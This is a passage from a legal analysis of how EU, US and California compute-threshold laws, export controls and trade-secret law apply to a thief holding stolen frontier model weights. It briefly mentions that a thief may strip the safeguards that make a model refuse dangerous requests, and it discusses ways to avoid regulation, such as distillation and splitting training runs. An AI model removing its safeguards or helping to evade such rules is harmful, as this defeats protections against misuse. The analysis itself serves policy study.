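M > C / 3

where M is the compute used for the modification and C the training compute of the original model. For A's model,

C / 3 = (3 × 10^26) / 3 = 10^26 FLOP.

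The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered small changes to large models while missing large changes to small ones.

Some modifiers cannot be expected to know C, for example because the original provider has not told them, and cannot estimate it either. Paragraph 64 gives them a substitute. If the original is a model with systemic risk, they use a third of the threshold for the presumption:

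10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

For other models, the threshold is a third of 10^23, the figure used to help identify general-purpose models. The three training runs in Case 3 compare with the two thresholds as follows.

| B's further training | Line of 10^26, if B knows or can estimate C | Line of 3.3 × 10^24, if it can do neither |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 5 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
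| 1.5 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The middle run uses half the compute B needs to become a provider under the main threshold, but fifteen times what B needs under the substitute, which applies when B doesn't know A's training compute. The main threshold rises with the compute A used, while the substitute is fixed. The two would be equal for a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, but for A's model the main threshold is thirty times higher. Not knowing A's training compute therefore makes B more likely to count as a provider, so B has good reason to find it out.

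If B is over the threshold and supplies the modified model in the EU, it has the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, because the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities like the original. Some of B's other duties are lighter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that a modifier's obligations are limited to the modification. The Commission applies this limit to the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training content, so B would document its own training run and data but would not have to reconstruct A's.

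The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indication of that. The holder of a stolen model may want to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. That can take far less than 2 × 10^24 operations, yet it could greatly increase the systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that B had become a provider even though B was far below both thresholds. But the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present, and a firm that had stayed well below the published threshold could fairly object to being fined.

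The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a series of modifications. B could make three modifications using 5 × 10^25 operations each, all below the 10^26 threshold, and reach the same total of 1.5 × 10^26 as in the last row of the table. Adding them up would be the natural approach, since the Commission interprets "model" broadly and considers cumulative compute elsewhere.

### Can a thief estimate the original compute?

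The threshold that applies to B depends on whether B could estimate A's training compute. Paragraph 64 refers modifiers to the European Commission's general instructions for estimating compute. Both methods in those instructions require information that an outsider may lack. The hardware method requires the number of chips A used and how long they ran. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D requires the number of training tokens, D, which the stolen files do not record.

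B may know C from training logs it took when it broke into A's systems. If not, it could estimate C from the number of tokens or a description of the computing cluster, if A has published either. Otherwise it could use the model's test scores. With Epoch AI's average error of a factor of 2.2, an estimate for A's model could be anywhere from about 1.4 × 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^26, which puts a third of it between 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26. B's middle run of 5 × 10^25 would be over the line only near the bottom of that range. This estimate is too rough for the Commission's 30% margin, so under a strict reading the lower line would apply to B.

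But B does not need an exact figure. To stay below the main line with its middle run, it only has to show that A used at least three times as much, or 1.5 × 10^26 operations. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, that means

D ≥ (1.5 × 10^26) / (6 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^13,

or 25 trillion tokens. The Commission's own worked examples include two small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens each. It is therefore plausible that A used more than 25 trillion for a much larger model, though this is not proof, and the Commission might reasonably ask for some.

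The holder has even less excuse for not knowing that the presumption of systemic risk applies. A trillion-parameter model passes 10^25 operations once it is trained on more than about 1.7 trillion tokens. Every language model for which the Commission's examples give a token count was trained on more than that, though the largest has only 3.8 billion parameters. Anyone who can count the parameters in A's files should therefore realise that the model is over the threshold.

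### A holder that is already a provider

In **Case 4**, B already has duties under the Act because of a model it trained itself. B must draw up documentation for each model it places on the market, and assess the systemic risk of each one in the systemic-risk class. It can use a single copyright policy for all of them. None of these duties requires B to list other models it possesses. The American survey of 2024 came closer to requiring this, since its legal basis called for reports on who possessed the weights of any dual-use foundation model.

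B's obligations change if it uses A's weights in its own model. It might average the two sets of weights, or start a new training run from A's. Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, B then has to add A's compute to its own. If B's model had taken 5 × 10^25 operations, the new total would be 3.5 × 10^26. This case is the closest the Act comes to making a holder disclose a theft, because B must keep its technical documentation up to date and the documentation has to cover the training process. If B completes it honestly, it will show that most of the training was not B's.

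B could largely avoid this through distillation, training its own model on answers from A's. Under the European Commission's counting rules, B would add to its compute total only the operations A's model used to write those answers, if B keeps the answers private, and not the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train A's model. The compute figure by itself would look quite ordinary, though B's documentation should still describe how it produced the training data.

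### Notification and designation

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before a large training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold.

This timetable does not work for a thief. A's model passed 10^25 operations before B had a copy, and the two-week deadline may have passed before the break-in. The only workable reading is that B's two weeks start when B becomes a provider, or perhaps when it decides to launch the model in the EU. B would then have to report the training compute in FLOP to two significant figures, which for an unmodified copy is 3.0 × 10^26, and explain how it arrived at the figure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for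 providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must file such notifications through EU SEND, a secure online service. The required details do not include how the provider obtained the weights, but explaining such a large figure would almost certainly raise that question.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody notifies it. Article 52(1) lets it do so when it learns of such a model in some other way. Article 52(4) lets it do so on the basis of the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Training compute is only one of these criteria, which also include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. For instance, a model counts as having a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 business users in the EU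 have access to it. None of the criteria requires a minimum amount of compute.

Designation is therefore useful for a distilled model whose compute is below 10^25, or for a copy whose training history nobody can establish. The Commission could test what the model can do and classify it accordingly. But designation determines only the model's class. The resulting duties fall on the provider, so designating B's copy places no duty on B if B is not the provider.

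### Military use and holders outside the EU

Many of the most likely thieves are foreign states or groups that work for them. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before supplying a model there. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Theft does not in itself breach the Act, so a representative who discovered that B had stolen the model would not have to report B for that alone.

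The Act mostly does not apply to states. Article 2(3), in Osborne Clarke's text, excludes AI systems that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body does so. This exclusion is not limited to the armed forces and agencies of EU countries, so a foreign intelligence service that ran A's model only for espionage could rely on it just as the French army could.

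The exclusion covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so the model rules arguably still apply to a model inside an excluded system. This would rarely matter in practice, because an intelligence service that keeps a stolen model for its own analysts does not supply it to anyone, and the Commission would have to rely on its broad view of internal use to claim otherwise. The word "exclusively" matters more. If the service passed the model to a state-owned company that sold a chatbot in Europe, the company could not claim the exclusion for the chatbot.

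Two research exclusions also give B little help. The first covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it would not apply if A developed its model as a commercial product. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. B could rely on it while fine-tuning the stolen model, but not once it started selling the result.

### Enforcement since August 2026

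For the first year, the rules on models applied without penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, request measures such as mitigating a risk or recalling a model, and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is 15 million euros for any company with a turnover of up to 500 million. If B is a new company with little revenue, this fine would be less than a tenth of the roughly 210 million dollars in chip rental that it avoided by stealing the model. A recall would probably worry B more, but it would only take the model off the EU market and would leave the weights on B's machines. Getting them back would require other laws, such as those on trade secrets.

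B might also try to claim extra time. Article 111(3) gives providers of models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this wording ties the date to the model. If A had launched its model in the EU in June 2025, B could argue that its copy is the same model and gets the same grace period. But if the copy is the same model, A has already placed it on the market, and B is not a provider with duties to postpone.

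If B is not the model's provider, national authorities can still act against the app it sells. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that since 27 July 2026 the AI Office has been solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. B's app runs on A's model, so national market surveillance authorities would normally remain responsible for it. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order B to correct, withdraw or recall it, generally within 15 working days at most. The authority can do this without knowing how many operations went into the model or who performed them.

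## Export control and theft law: rules that follow the weights, from 2025

In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful AI models to the list of items that need a licence to leave the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had already proposed quarterly reports on training runs, issued the rule and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike the reporting proposal, the new rule covered anyone who moved the weights, even if they had never trained, sold or modified a model.

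### Weights on the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting such weights, sending them from one foreign country to another, or passing them to a different user within a foreign country required a licence for every destination, unless an exception applied. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, notes that the entry had its own "foreign direct product rule", which extends US controls to items made abroad with American technology. The entry could therefore cover a model trained outside the United States.

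Theft was one of the Bureau's main reasons for the rule. The Bureau already worried that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it thought the risk was greater for weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere instantly.

A's model, at 3 × 10^26 operations, would have been on the list, and so would every copy of it. If B is abroad and copies the files from A's servers in California, the weights have left the United States without a licence. On the natural reading, B exported them, although the regulations were written with willing senders in mind. If B is an American who keeps the copy on machines in California, the weights have not left the country and the export rule does not apply. B's location therefore matters more than its plans for the model, and in **Case 1** an overseas B that tells nobody about its copy is already in breach of the export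 rule.

In **Case 2**, B could sell answers from the stolen model all over the world without exporting the weights again. The Bureau placed no new restrictions on access to a model through an app or an API, because the user never receives the weights. In **Case 3**, B's further training would presumably have left the model on the list, and in **Case 4** B's own models would have made no difference.

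Thieves don't apply for licences, so an item control works in practice through the people a thief has to deal with, such as hosting companies, buyers and business partners. The rule's guidance could have helped them more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* gave cloud companies, as a warning sign, a request from certain foreign firms for computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. A holder who only ran a finished model would not have triggered that warning.

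### Dealing in an illegally exported item

An older provision of the export regulations covers those business partners better. General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing with an item when they know that someone has violated the regulations, or is about to, in connection with it. The forbidden dealings include selling, buying, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, so deliberately not asking does not protect a buyer.

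This closes most of the gap in Case 2 for a stolen model on the control list, because the breach still attaches to the item however many times it changes hands. B may not be exporting the weights by selling answers, but it is using an item that it knows left the country illegally. A data centre in another country that stores the files for B would be in the same position once A had sent it evidence of the theft.

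The Bureau has used the prohibition in this way for hardware. In May 2025 it issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips, naming models in Huawei's Ascend series. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a firm dealing in such chips should check that the transfer of production technology from the chip's designer to its manufacturer was authorised, and that the finished chip then moved legally. A company that only buys a chip can thus be liable because that technology was transferred without authorisation before the chip was made.

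However, the prohibition applies only if there has been an export-control violation or one is intended. If exporting the weights needs no licence, acquiring them illegally under some other law does not trigger it. Its usefulness against the holder of a stolen model therefore depended on the licence requirement under 4E091, which was short-lived.

### Eighteen months on paper

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement later. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the Under Secretary in charge of the Bureau had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

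The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026, that the rule remained legally in effect despite the announcement, because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also held that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because export violations have a five-year limitation period and General Prohibition 10 could create complications.

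The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and states that nobody ever enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule have been removed.

This leaves an odd period of about eighteen months. If B took A's weights abroad in June 2026, it exported a listed item without a licence, and the five-year limit on prosecution has not run out. Honest exporters from that period can argue that they relied on the government's announcement, but a thief would find that argument harder to make. Even so, I would be surprised to see a prosecution, because officials would have to revive a rule that their own department has disowned.

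For thefts since 19 November, whether B violates export law depends on who and where it is. Unpublished weights probably remain subject to the export regulations, as most American technology is, but most exports of unlisted technology need no licence. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, companies on the government's blacklists, and military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A foreign intelligence service that stole A's model could still be violating export law, and General Prohibition 10 could still apply to anyone who knowingly handled its copy. An ordinary criminal group in a friendly country would probably not be violating export law.

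### The letter to Anthropic and the new rule on chips

Between the non-enforcement announcement and the formal rescission, the Commerce Department applied export law directly to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. On 12 June 2026 it sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and by 1 July the department had lifted the controls, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

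The letter did not use the compute threshold. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives the letter's two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a power to require licences where an item might reach a hostile country's military intelligence. Commentators mostly doubted whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, wondered whether the export would be the weights, the inference or the capability. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that customers abroad use such models while the weights stay in the United States.

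That difficulty does not arise with theft, because export law was designed to cover things like copied files. But a letter of this type imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. Someone who had stolen Mythos from Anthropic in June would not have received the letter, so this control, unlike 4E091, did not apply to whoever held the weights.

No new control on weights has replaced 4E091. The Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring permits for AI chip exports worldwide but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November rule that removed 4E091 is also about chips. That rule fits Khawam's argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can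 work only at the right chokepoints. The same is largely true of stolen weights, and a thief still needs chips to run them.

Under the new rule, supplying advanced chips to a data centre requires a licence if the supplier knows that the data centre will rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is

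989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This limit is far below the 101,000 chips that would have made a cluster reportable under the 2023 order. If B is a Chinese company selling access to A's model from 10,000 rented H100s in Malaysia, it is using about thirteen times the limit. If it runs the model privately on 25 H100s, it is using about 3% of the limit, and the data centre would need a licence only if other customers from those countries brought the total up to the limit.

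WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule imposes obligations on companies that possess the chips after export, including companies outside the United States. They have to find out who owns and controls their customers, but not where a customer's model came from, so a stolen model looks the same to them as one the customer developed. Like the 2023 order, the rule bases its obligations on possession of hardware.

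### Possessing a stolen trade secret

With 4E091 gone, the American laws that apply most directly to B are older theft laws. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, or to receive, buy or possess one knowing it was stolen. B can therefore commit an offence just by possessing the copy, which was not true under any of the compute laws.

The Act contains two offences. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years. To prove ordinary theft, prosecutors must show that B meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. This is easy to show in Case 2, but harder in Case 1 if B is a hobbyist who copied the weights out of curiosity.

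Training compute matters here too, but only to the size of the fine. An organisation convicted of either offence can be fined up to three times the value of the secret, including the research costs it avoided by stealing. B avoided about 210 million dollars in chip rental alone, so its maximum fine would be at least 630 million dollars. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a company with little revenue is 15 million euros.

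All of this assumes that weights are trade secrets. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Closed weights fit this description well. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added them to its export control list, it called them valuable intellectual property and reasoned that model designs and code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than weights are to train. Copyright fits less well because no person chose the numbers. Courts do not seem to have ruled directly on whether weights qualify as trade secrets, however. B's one argument worth making would be that A's security was too weak to count as reasonable, and B would first cite the break-in as evidence. That argument usually fails against a company that restricted access and kept logs, because reasonable measures need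 not be perfect.

The most relevant recent prosecution concerned AI infrastructure rather than model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential material on Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers, while building his own technology company in China. The verdict shows that a jury will treat confidential AI engineering as a trade secret and convict someone for taking it on a foreign government's behalf. The same reasoning would extend readily to weights, which are easier to identify and value than a collection of design documents.

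The other main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It covers B's break-in, whatever B meant to do with the files. Ding, however, was an insider, and the Act would not necessarily cover an employee who had permission to open the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with legitimate access to information does not breach the relevant part of the Act by using it for a bad purpose. The Act is also of little use against someone who receives the copy later and never touched A's computers.

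### The later buyer

Suppose a third company, C, buys the weights from B. C did not train the model or break into any systems, and it may have paid a fair price.

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive explicitly covers this situation. It prohibits acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret if, at that time, the person knew or ought to have known that it came, directly or indirectly, from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. Because the test applies separately to each use, a lawful buyer can later become an unlawful user. If C buys the weights in good faith in February and receives a convincing letter from A in June saying they were stolen, any further use is unlawful. In practice, few buyers could claim good faith for long, because hardly any company sells the complete weights of a closed frontier model, and C could ask A whether B had a licence.

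Under the Directive, a court can let C keep using the secret in return for payment if C was honest at the start, an injunction would harm C disproportionately, and money would reasonably satisfy A. The payment cannot exceed what a licence would have cost for the same period. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly allows civil claims against a buyer who knew or had reason to know of the theft, but the criminal offence requires actual knowledge.

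Trade-secret law can also cover a model distilled from a stolen one, which the compute rules mostly cannot. Under the Directive, goods are "infringing" if they benefit significantly from a trade secret that somebody acquired unlawfully, and selling them is unlawful for anyone who knew or should have known this. A small model trained on answers from A's model might meet that test. It is uncertain whether a model delivered over the internet counts as "goods", but the rule fits the facts better than any count of operations. Both systems allow reverse engineering by someone who obtained the product lawfully, which excludes a thief.

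If B posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, the weights may stop being secret. B remains liable for what it did, but A could find it hard to stop the people who downloaded the files. In a similar case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused an injunction over a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the information had already spread so widely that it had probably lost its protection.

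### Foreign companies and foreign states

The Economic Espionage Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American person or company, or if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the offence. Copying files from a server in California should satisfy the second condition. The same rule has helped owners in civil cases such as *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024), in which a federal appeals court let Motorola claim Hytera's worldwide profits from stolen code and documents. The court allowed this because Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had marketed the products in the United States.

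Damages are hard to collect from a defendant with no American assets. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Foreign states are even harder to sue because they are generally immune in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court dismissed a claim over spyware on a computer in Maryland because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights from overseas, the developer would probably face the same obstacle.

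Sanctions can apply to some of these holders. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreign persons who knowingly commit, or benefit significantly from, a major theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. A state-owned company that received A's weights from an intelligence service could lose access to American banks and suppliers, even though no court could make it return them. European courts can more easily target such a company's sales by stopping it from offering the model in the EU, wherever the theft took place.

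### What a court can order

If A finds B within a court's jurisdiction, it can seek broad remedies. An American judge can forbid B to use the weights, award A damages for its losses as well as B's gains, and in extraordinary cases order the seizure of B's machines before B knows about the lawsuit. The Directive provides for injunctions, damages and the destruction of files. But no order can establish that B has handed over every copy.

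Until the case ends, including the months or years when nobody knows about the theft, B risks being caught but has no duty to give anyone information about the model. It does not have to test whether the model can help make a biological weapon, publish a safety policy, keep any safeguards on the model or tell a regulator that the copy exists. A developer who trained the same model would have some of these duties in the EU.

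A can also choose not to use its civil remedies. It may prefer to keep the theft quiet, or it may settle. Suppose B has removed the safeguards and built a profitable product on the copy, and A settles for 300 million dollars and grants B a licence. Prosecutors could still charge B for the original theft, but as between A and B, B's continued use of the model would be lawful. Trade-secret law would not require either of them to check what the altered model could do.

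## California from SB 1047 to SB 53, 2024 to 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the state's first attempt at a compute law, was more explicit about copies than the US order of 2023 or the EU's AI Act. It had a term for an unmodified copy of a regulated model and a separate threshold for anyone who fine-tuned one. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed the bill, and both houses passed it in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its definitions still help in reading SB 53, which Wiener also proposed and California adopted a year later. SB 53 leaves out most of the earlier bill's provisions on copies.

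### Copies and fine-tuned versions in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models". The main test was whether training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars in cloud computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures. At Heim and Koessler's price of 70 million dollars per 10^26 operations, a model would have met the cost requirement only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A's model, at 3 × 10^26 operations and 210 million dollars, would have met both requirements.

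Under the bill, a later version of such a model was a "covered model derivative". The term included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. B's copy in Cases 1 and 2 would therefore have been a derivative as soon as B had it.

A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars, would have become a new covered model. Fine-tuning with less compute was supposed to produce a derivative, but the clause also required the fine-tuning to cost more than 10 million dollars. At the same price per operation, 10 million dollars buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so only runs between 1.4 and 3 × 10^25 would have qualified under the clause as written. B's smallest run, at 2 × 10^24 operations and about 1.4 million dollars, would have cost too little. This looks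 like a drafting mistake, since it is hard to see why anyone would include an untouched copy and leave out a lightly fine-tuned one. A court might have avoided the gap by treating the lightly fine-tuned copy as a covered model under the main test, because 3.02 × 10^26 operations went into it.

None of this would have made B a "developer", and most of the duties fell on developers. A developer was a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one above the threshold. B does neither in Cases 1 and 2, nor in the smallest run of Case 3. The larger runs in Case 3, of 5 × 10^25 operations (about 35 million dollars) and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, would each have made B a developer.

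Before it began fine-tuning, B would then have had to write a safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down and protect A's stolen weights against unauthorised access. It could not have sold the finished model, or used it for its own business, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. None of this would have applied to a foreign intelligence service, however much it trained the model, because the bill defined a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body.

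For an unmodified stolen copy, the word "derivative" mainly extended A's duties. The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to keep both the model and its derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Some of the bill's duties, including being able to carry out a shutdown, covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, but this duty of care also covered those it did not control. A might therefore have been held responsible for weak security that let B take the model, while B had no duty to the state for running it.

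Two provisions came closer to covering B. One was the ban on risky use, which applied to any developer using "a covered model or covered model derivative", even if it had not trained that model. In **Case 4**, where B is already a developer because of its own model, the ban would have covered its use of A's model too.

The other was a set of duties for companies operating computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, ask whether it intended to train one and be able to shut down the machines. A customer running A's model on 25 H100s would never reach that level. But 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in about 70 days, enough to make a new covered model by fine-tuning. A large commercial service in **Case 2** might therefore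 have had to give the operator its name and payment details, but B could have truthfully said that it did not intend to train a covered model.

### From the veto to a narrower law

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto of SB 1047 to objections from the technology industry. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, Newsom objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

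SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish what they do about risk. It has no rule against releasing a dangerous model and no duties for cluster operators. According to a later committee analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. It removed independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from 100 million dollars to 500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to one million.

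SB 53 also drops the word "derivative." It uses one term for the model and one for the person, with a subclass for persons with high revenue, and B's position depends on how these terms relate to each other.

### The model is covered, but the thief is not

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 53 omits the cost test in SB 1047. The definition does not mention who trained the model or who has it now, so A's original and B's copy are both frontier models.

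A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the specifications for a frontier model. In **Case 1**, B is not a frontier developer because it has trained nothing and has used computing power only for inference.

In **Case 2**, SB 53's deployment duties do not apply to B, because they apply only to frontier developers and selling a model does not make B a frontier developer. B does deploy A's model when it sells access to it, since the law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

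The statutory definition of a frontier developer does not mention deploying a model, and the National Law Review's summary refers only to training. Some summaries are less precise. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, describes the law's targets as including any company with over 500 million dollars in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". Under that description, the law would cover B in Case 2 if B's revenue exceeded that amount.

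The gap also applies to models acquired lawfully. If A went bankrupt and a company bought its model's weights from the liquidator, the buyer could sell access to the model without becoming a frontier developer, unless it had trained a frontier model itself. This would be true even if the buyer belonged to the same corporate group as A, because the Act combines affiliates' revenues but not their training.

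### Two ways to count B's training

In **Case 3**, B does train the model. Subdivision (h) of section 22757.11 defines a frontier developer, and subdivision (i)(2) sets the rule for counting a frontier model's compute. Under that rule, the total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The result depends on whether the same rule applies to the compute that B itself must have used to be a frontier developer.

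Under what can be called the own-compute reading, B must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, or have started a run in which it intends to. The counting rule determines whether the model is a frontier model, while subdivision (h) separately concerns what the person did. Of the three runs in Case 3, only the one of 1.5 × 10^26 operations qualifies.

Under the combined reading, A's compute counts toward B's total. Subdivision (h) requires enough compute to meet the specifications "found in subdivision (i)", and one of those specifications is that the original run counts. On this reading, B has trained a model with a total of 3.02, 3.5 or 4.5 × 10^26 operations, depending on the version, and is a frontier developer in all three.

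| B's further training | Developer under SB 1047? | Frontier developer under SB 53, own compute only? | Frontier developer under SB 53, with A's compute added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wording favours the own-compute reading. Subdivision (h) refers to computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and A used the first 3 × 10^26 operations before B had a copy. B benefits from that computation, but it is a stretch to say that B used it to train the model.

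The combined reading also leaves part of the definition with little effect. If anyone who trained a frontier model further were a frontier developer, the legislature could have stopped after "a frontier model". The extra clause would still cover a run that has started but has not yet passed 10^26, because it refers to intended compute. But the words "has used" would add nothing, and courts are reluctant to read a statute so that some of its words are pointless.

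Supporters of the combined reading can fairly point out that subdivision (h) refers to all of subdivision (i), not just the figure of 10^26, and that the "preceding foundation model" need not be one the developer made itself. But the counting rule has a clear purpose that does not depend on either point, which is to stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total and is over the threshold, although neither stage passes it alone.

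The same rule would cover B if it split its own training into several runs. Suppose B trains A's model further in three runs of 5 × 10^25 operations each. The first two runs total exactly 10^26, so B exceeds that threshold only with the third. If B planned all three from the start, it arguably became a frontier developer when the first began. The European Commission's guidelines, by comparison, leave open how to treat a series of modifications.

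Like the broad reading of the 2023 order, the combined reading might cover people who fine-tune freely available models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even a graduate student with a few chips. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that trivial fine-tuning does not count, which would spare some students, but the Act does not set a figure for what is material. The European Commission set its fine-tuning threshold at a third of the original compute and SB 1047 set one at 3 × 10^25 operations, so California's legislators knew how to write one. SB 53 has none, which suggests that they did not mean to cover these people separately.

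Section 5(b) instructs courts to construe the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A judge would probably like to use that instruction against a company that has stolen a frontier model, removed its safeguards and put it on sale. But the California Legislature wanted SB 53 both to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems and to avoid burdening smaller companies. Its findings also acknowledge that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", which makes it harder to argue that courts should fill the gap themselves. Liberal construction can help a court choose between two natural meanings, but here one meaning is much more natural than the other.

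The burden on a small developer would be light, which weakens the complaint about graduate students. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most of the Act's requirements apply only above both the compute and the revenue thresholds. A court that wanted to adopt the combined reading could say that a short public report is a small burden. Even so, B should expect to win this argument with its two smaller runs.

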